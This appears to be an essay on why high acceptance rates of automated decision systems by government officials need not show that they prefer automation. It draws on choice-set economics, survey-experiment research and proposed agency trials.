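Observers often do not know what was in the choice set C. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. Sometimes the data do not record the options, as when a researcher knows which hospital a patient went to but not which ones the doctor offered. In other cases people do not know all their options, as when someone shopping for a computer does not know every model on sale. Both can happen in a government office. A log may record that an official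 accepted a recommendation but not that the manual form was offline, and an official who has never heard of the override button cannot consider using it.

Barseghyan and colleagues show what an observer can learn by assuming only that everyone had some minimum number of options. If n options exist and each person could take at least k of them, a person's choice must be among their n − k + 1 favourites. When an official has two possible options and k is 2, the choice must be the official's favourite, but if k is 1, it could be their first or second preference, which rules out nothing. The observer can still learn about preferences from the data if they know that at most a certain share of people had only one option, and the smaller that share, the more they can learn.

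Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Some earlier studies of risky choices had inferred an implausibly strong dislike of risk. Barseghyan and colleagues found that a mild dislike could explain the deductibles if many households had not chosen from the full list. For more than three in four households, the model could explain the choice only by assuming a shorter list. A researcher who assumes that everyone considered every option can therefore mistake the effect of having fewer options for a strong preference.

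### What 95% acceptance can mean

In a hypothetical agency, 100 officials each receive one output from an automated decision system, and 95 accept it. Seventy of the officials had no usable manual option, and all 70 accepted. The other 30 could have decided the case manually, and 25 of them accepted the output and 5 overrode it.

Suppose for now that officials with a real choice accept if they prefer automation and override if they prefer the manual process. Then 25 officials prefer automation, 5 prefer the manual process, and the preferences of the other 70 are unknown. The records fit equally well with any agency-wide share preferring automation from 25%, if none of the 70 do, to 95%, if all of them do.

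More generally, if a is the acceptance rate and s is the share of officials who had no manual option and therefore accepted, then

a − s ≤ share who prefer automation ≤ a

The width of the range equals s, the share of officials without an option, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. With 100,000 officials in the same proportions, the range would still run from 25% to 95%.

An observer can get a different answer only by adding assumptions or new information.

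| What the observer assumes or learns | Share who prefer automation |
|---|---|
| All 100 officials could have decided manually | 95% |
| Nothing about the preferences of the 70 | 25–95% |
| The 70 like automation as much as the 30 do | 83% |
| The 70 like it no more than the 30 do | 25–83% |
| The 70 like it at least as much as the 30 do | 83–95% |
| 6 of the 70 changed the data to get a different result | 25–89% |
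| 10 of the 25 accepted because they feared a penalty | 15–95% |
| The 5 overrides show disagreement with one output only | 25–100% |

The assumption in the top row is false in this example, but Barseghyan and colleagues describe it as the most common approach, one that researchers often leave unstated. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) explains that assuming people had options they did not have generally produces estimates that stay wrong however much data the researcher collects. Here, the odds of accepting are 19 to 1 among all officials, but only 5 to 1 among those who had a choice.

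The figure of 83% comes from a different approach, which Crawford and colleagues trace to the economist Charles Manski in 1977. The observer treats the overall acceptance rate as an average across choice sets, weighted by how many people have each one:

0.95 = (0.70 × 1) + (0.30 × 25/30)

Officials without a manual option always accept, and those who have one accept 25 times out of 30, or about 83% of the time. An observer could calculate this rate from only the 95% overall acceptance rate and the 70% share of officials without a manual option. Applying the 83% rate to the whole agency also requires assuming that officials' options are unrelated to their preferences. Most of the methods that Crawford and colleagues survey rely on a similar assumption.

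In a real agency it could fail in either direction. Managers might remove the manual process from routine cases, where officials are happiest to leave the work to software. The 70 would then like automation more than the 30 do, and the true share would lie between 83% and 95%. But managers might also remove it in offices where staff had overridden the system too often, and the share would then be below 83%. Barseghyan and colleagues allow for any connection between options and preferences, but they usually get a range rather than a single figure.

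The last two rows show that even the choices of the 30 need interpreting. An official may override one output because it is wrong and still want to use the system for the next hundred cases. To learn what officials think of automation in general, an observer would need to follow the same people over many cases or ask them.

### When the menu changes the choice

The examples so far assume that an official's preferences stay the same whatever options are available. Economists often express this assumption with a consistency rule called Sen's property α, which says that the best option in a set must also be the best in any subset that contains it.

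An official could violate property α for good reasons. Suppose an official can accept the software's output, decide the case manually or ask a supervisor, and decides manually. The agency then removes the option of asking a supervisor. According to property α, the official should still decide manually, because they were not using the removed option. But the official may have taken that option as a sign that the agency welcomed doubts about the software, and may start accepting outputs once it is gone.

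Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that the act of choosing can matter in its own right, partly because people may care about the process, including who makes the choice. An official who agrees that a family should lose a benefit may still prefer that the computer issue the refusal, because signing it personally feels different. An observer who compares only the outcomes would see no reason for the official to prefer either process.

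People may also have to choose before they have made up their minds. An official who must close a claim by Friday may still be unsure whether to believe the claimant's explanation. If the official accepts the system's output, that shows what they do when undecided, but it is weak evidence that they consider the system better. Sen argues that economists can fit both reasons into a theory in which people pursue their goals, but only if they substantially modify the usual assumptions about consistent choice.

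### Forbidden, slow, risky or badly designed

The 70 officials without a usable manual option may have faced different obstacles. Managers may have forbidden the manual process or left too little time for it. Using it may have been risky for the official, or the agency may have designed it badly.

If an agency forbids the manual process, an official's acceptance of the automated system shows only that the official follows the rules. Some Polish managers banned overrides, so the fact that their clerks accepted the profiles cannot show what the clerks thought of them. The clerks could still resign or break the rule, but few people would give up a job over one profile.

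Officials can still choose to decide a case manually when doing so is slow. If it takes 28 minutes longer, an official who accepts the system's output reveals that they didn't think a manual decision was worth 28 minutes that day. The same official might decide differently on a quieter day. Under severe time pressure, officials can't decide most cases manually. But an official who has time to check some outputs can choose which ones, and an observer can learn from those choices which outputs the official trusts least.

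When overriding a system is risky, an official who accepts its answer shows a preference for the combination of that answer and protection from blame. The official may still believe that the system is worse than their own judgment. Fear of a supervisor can also affect how officials use a prediction they are free to ignore, which is one explanation for the pattern of early meetings in the Fribourg experiment.

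A badly designed manual process can put officials off for reasons unrelated to human judgement. An official may have to retype the whole file, for instance, or fill in four compulsory boxes. Accepting the system's output then shows only that the official prefers the system to that version of the manual process. An agency that took this as enthusiasm for automation might abolish the manual process when it only needed to improve the design.

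### Defaults and acquired tastes

Officials can also end up with an outcome they didn't choose, because a default takes effect if they do nothing. For example, the software's decision might become final at midnight unless someone changes it. Barseghyan and colleagues mention a similar problem with household electricity customers, who may stay with their existing supplier without considering another.

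An agency could measure how much the default affects officials' choices by reversing it for a random half of them. Suppose all the officials have a usable manual option, and 95% end up with the system's output when acceptance is the default, compared with 60% when manual handling is the default. If nobody picks an option just to defy the default, 60% want the system either way, 5% want to decide manually either way, and 35% follow the default. The share who prefer automation then lies between 60% and 95%. Some of the 35% may have no preference, while others may be too busy to change the setting or may take the default as advice from their managers.

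Even a free and active choice can reflect earlier restrictions. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want what they can get and stop wanting what they cannot. An official who has worked without a manual option for ten years may come to see reading files as a waste of time. If the agency then restores the manual process, the official may turn it down, and a study of that choice would record a preference for automation.

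This preference may be real, and the official may have good reasons for it. Ten years of use could have taught them that the software is reliable. But they may also have forgotten how to assess a file themselves, or never have learned. Learning about the system and adapting to a lack of alternatives produce the same answer in a survey. A researcher could partly separate the two by giving randomly chosen officials several weeks of training and practice in manual work before offering the choice. If many changed their minds, unfamiliarity would explain part of the original preference.

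Adaptation also complicates comparisons between new and experienced staff. A recruit who has only ever used the system may like it more than a senior colleague who first learned to do the work manually. Each may prefer the method they learned first, so neither has a neutral starting point.

### Asking officials in a survey

Survey experiments avoid the problem of unknown choice sets because the researcher decides which options people see. In the second part of their review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) list further advantages over data from real choices. With real choices, observers often do not know the features of the options people turned down, and the options in a market may be too alike to reveal what people care about. A survey can present officials with a manual process that allows 40 minutes per case, even if no office has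 ever had one.

*What are the priorities of bureaucrats?* (Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to measure officials' preferences "uninfluenced by real-world constraints". It studied public procurement, the buying of goods and services for government, rather than automated decision systems. Procurement records are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A government may pay a high price because its official did not mind, because few firms made an offer, because the firms colluded, or because the rules prohibited a better type of auction.

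In late 2020, 933 procurement officials in Finland and Germany completed the survey. Each chose six times between two imaginary purchases, which differed at random in price, quality, number of bids, legal complaints, the winning firm's past record and whether that firm was local. Officials cared most about avoiding a firm that had served them badly before. An unexpectedly high price put them off about two-thirds as much. They cared little about whether the firm was local.

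When Tukiainen and colleagues asked officials directly what mattered most, the officials named quality, but they gave more weight to trust in the supplier when they made choices. An agency that asks its staff whether they prefer automation may therefore get a different answer from one that makes them weigh it against time, accuracy and control.

The officials surveyed did not face the constraints of a particular purchase, but they still answered as procurement officials, as instructed. They were much keener to avoid bad outcomes than to obtain good ones. Tukiainen and colleagues suggest that a desire to avoid criticism could explain this, in which case fear of blame may have affected officials' answers even though the survey was anonymous. Officials' preferences also closely matched what they saw as the interests of their offices. The researchers could not tell whether people with such preferences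 had joined the civil service or whether the service had shaped them, so the problem of adaptive preferences remains.

Surveys can also have hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose when nothing is at stake and what they would choose in reality. In the first part of their review, Haghani and Bliemer (2021) found mixed evidence on the size and direction of this bias. Experiments on health often find very little, while those on shopping and transport commonly find a lot. Choosing how to process a benefit claim is not much like any of these, and the bias could go either way. Officials might choose careful manual work more often in a survey because they don't have to put in the extra hours, or they might accept software more readily because they have never been embarrassed by its mistakes.

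Researchers can try to reduce the bias by warning respondents about it, asking them to promise to answer honestly, giving them time to think, or convincing them that the results will affect real decisions. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 articles that tested such methods in choice experiments and found that they worked overall, although results varied. Telling officials that their agency will act on the survey could make them take it seriously, but it could also encourage them to answer strategically, for example by rejecting every system if they fear for their jobs.

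### When officials want neither system

A survey can also leave out an option that people would want. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a plan to ask British adults to choose between two tools for screening reports about children. The tools differ in how many children at risk they catch, how many safe families they spare an investigation, and how easy they are to understand. In some versions the tool makes a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it, and in others it only makes a recommendation.

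Participants have to choose one of the two tools and cannot ask for social workers to decide without either. This is reasonable for the plan's main purpose, which is to learn how much accuracy people would give up for transparency or human control. But someone who would rather have no tool has to pick the one they dislike less, and in the data that choice looks the same as support for the tool. The German experiment on delegating client contact may have had the same problem.

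*The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes chose between two imaginary lifestyle programmes. Each person did the same nine tasks twice, once with the option to choose neither programme and once without it. When participants could refuse, they did so 46% of the time on average, and more than a fifth refused every time, which the forced choices did not reveal.

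Offering "neither" only partly solves the problem, because people also choose it to avoid a difficult decision. Participants chose it more often if they had less education or if they had the option in the first half of the questionnaire. Veldwijk and colleagues cite research in which people consider a bad result worse if they caused it by acting than if they did nothing. An official who refuses both systems may therefore want manual work or may only want to avoid responsibility for choosing a system.

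A two-step question can show both which option people prefer and whether they want either. In *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, participants first chose which of two ways of assessing health apps they would recommend to their organisation, then chose between recommending that one and recommending none. The first answer shows which features people prefer, even if they go on to recommend neither option.

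Forced choices may still be good enough for comparing features. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* reports no significant difference in the importance of the incentives between choices with and without an opt-out. Veldwijk and colleagues also found mostly small differences. An agency that has already decided to buy a system could use a forced choice to learn which design its staff dislike least, but it would need to include an opt-out to learn whether they want a system at all.

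If a survey lets officials choose "neither" system, the researcher should also explain what working without one would involve. Otherwise, one respondent may imagine having a full hour for each file, while another imagines facing the present backlog without software. The explanation should include how long each manual case would take and who would deal with the rest of the queue.

### How to separate preference from constraint

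Agencies can start with their existing records. Crawford and colleagues suggest using people's past choices to identify options they must have had. An official who decided a case manually in March had that option then, and others doing similar work in the same office probably did too. This method works badly if the backlog has since grown, and it cannot identify an option that everyone had and nobody used. The agency could also ask officials, just after they close a case, whether they could have decided it without the system's output. Barseghyan and colleagues similarly call for researchers to measure choice sets directly.

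The agency has to give officials better options to find out what they would do with them. It could randomly assign officials 15, 30 or 45 minutes per case and adjust their caseloads so that they don't have to take the extra minutes from other claimants. If acceptance falls as the time increases and then levels off, officials who still accept at the longest times are probably not doing so for lack of time.

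The agency could also make an override as easy as an acceptance, with the same number of clicks and no warning message. Dropping the written reason for overrides would make them easier but leave no explanation for a court or an appeals team. Asking for an equally short reason for acceptances would make the two choices take similar effort and keep the record.

Some officials may prefer careful human review but lack the time or skill to do it themselves. The agency could set up a manual review team for them, with enough staff to take cases promptly. Officials might send cases there just to get rid of them, so the agency could discourage this by giving them another case of similar difficulty for each one they pass on.

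Protecting officials from blame is harder, because they have to believe in the protection. A promise from the head of the agency may not reassure an official whose supervisor can see every override. Officials would be more likely to trust the protection if supervisors couldn't see who had followed the system's output, and if people outside the office reviewed a sample of decisions without that information. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not fraud or neglect, because excusing those would put claimants at risk.

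Lastly, researchers need to record workarounds. Officials could write down their own view of a case before the output appears, and the software could log any later changes to the data. A second person could re-enter a random sample of cases from the original documents. Many corrections are honest, so a change after the output appears does not prove a workaround. Officials may also become more cautious if they know about the log, which is a reason to keep it from their managers.

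Testing these measures one at a time could be misleading. Suppose an agency randomly assigns officials to four groups and finds the following acceptance rates:

| | Usual exposure to blame | Protected from blame |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time | 95% | 92% |
| Enough time | 90% | 65% |

In this invented trial, extra time alone lowers acceptance by 5 points and protection alone lowers it by 3, but together they lower it by 30. Most officials who want to override the system need both. An agency that tested each change separately would conclude that nearly all its staff were content with the system.

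Such a trial would cost money. It would also affect real claimants, so the agency would need to check that no group received clearly worse decisions. Officials would know that the arrangement was temporary, and might not risk annoying a supervisor who would still be there afterwards. The trial would measure what officials want, which may differ from what is best for claimants. To learn what is best for claimants, the agency would have to track the outcomes of their cases.

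### The objection that all choices are constrained

A manager could object that the exercise is artificial, because nobody chooses with unlimited time and no consequences, and officials' constraints are part of the job. An agency that wants to know how many outputs its staff will accept next month can expect about 95%, regardless of how many staff would rather work manually. McFadden's "as if" rule could likewise describe a highway agency's decisions without revealing what anyone there wanted.

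This is right as long as nothing changes. But agencies often want to know what will happen if they hire more staff, simplify the override or give officials new legal protection, and each of these would change officials' options. Crawford and colleagues point out that predicting what people would do with different options can require understanding how they came to have their current ones.

If managers in the invented agency give the 70 officials a usable manual option, they cannot tell from the old acceptance rate how much manual work to prepare for. If they plan for 95% acceptance, they will expect 5 manual cases in every 100, which take two and a half hours at 30 minutes each. But if none of the 70 wants the system, there will be 75 manual cases, which take more than 37 hours.

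Which acceptances to count also depends on why acceptance is being measured. A workload forecast can include acceptances from officials who were unable to refuse, but those acceptances are not evidence that staff support the system. An agency that cited its 95% acceptance rate as a reason to abolish the manual process would be using acceptances from officials who lacked that option to justify taking it away from the 30 who still had it.

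The objection does show which alternatives are worth testing. If an agency could never spend more than 20 minutes on a case, it would gain little from learning that officials would prefer a manual process with two hours per case. A trial with 20 minutes per case, a simple override and credible protection from blame would measure a preference that the agency could act on.
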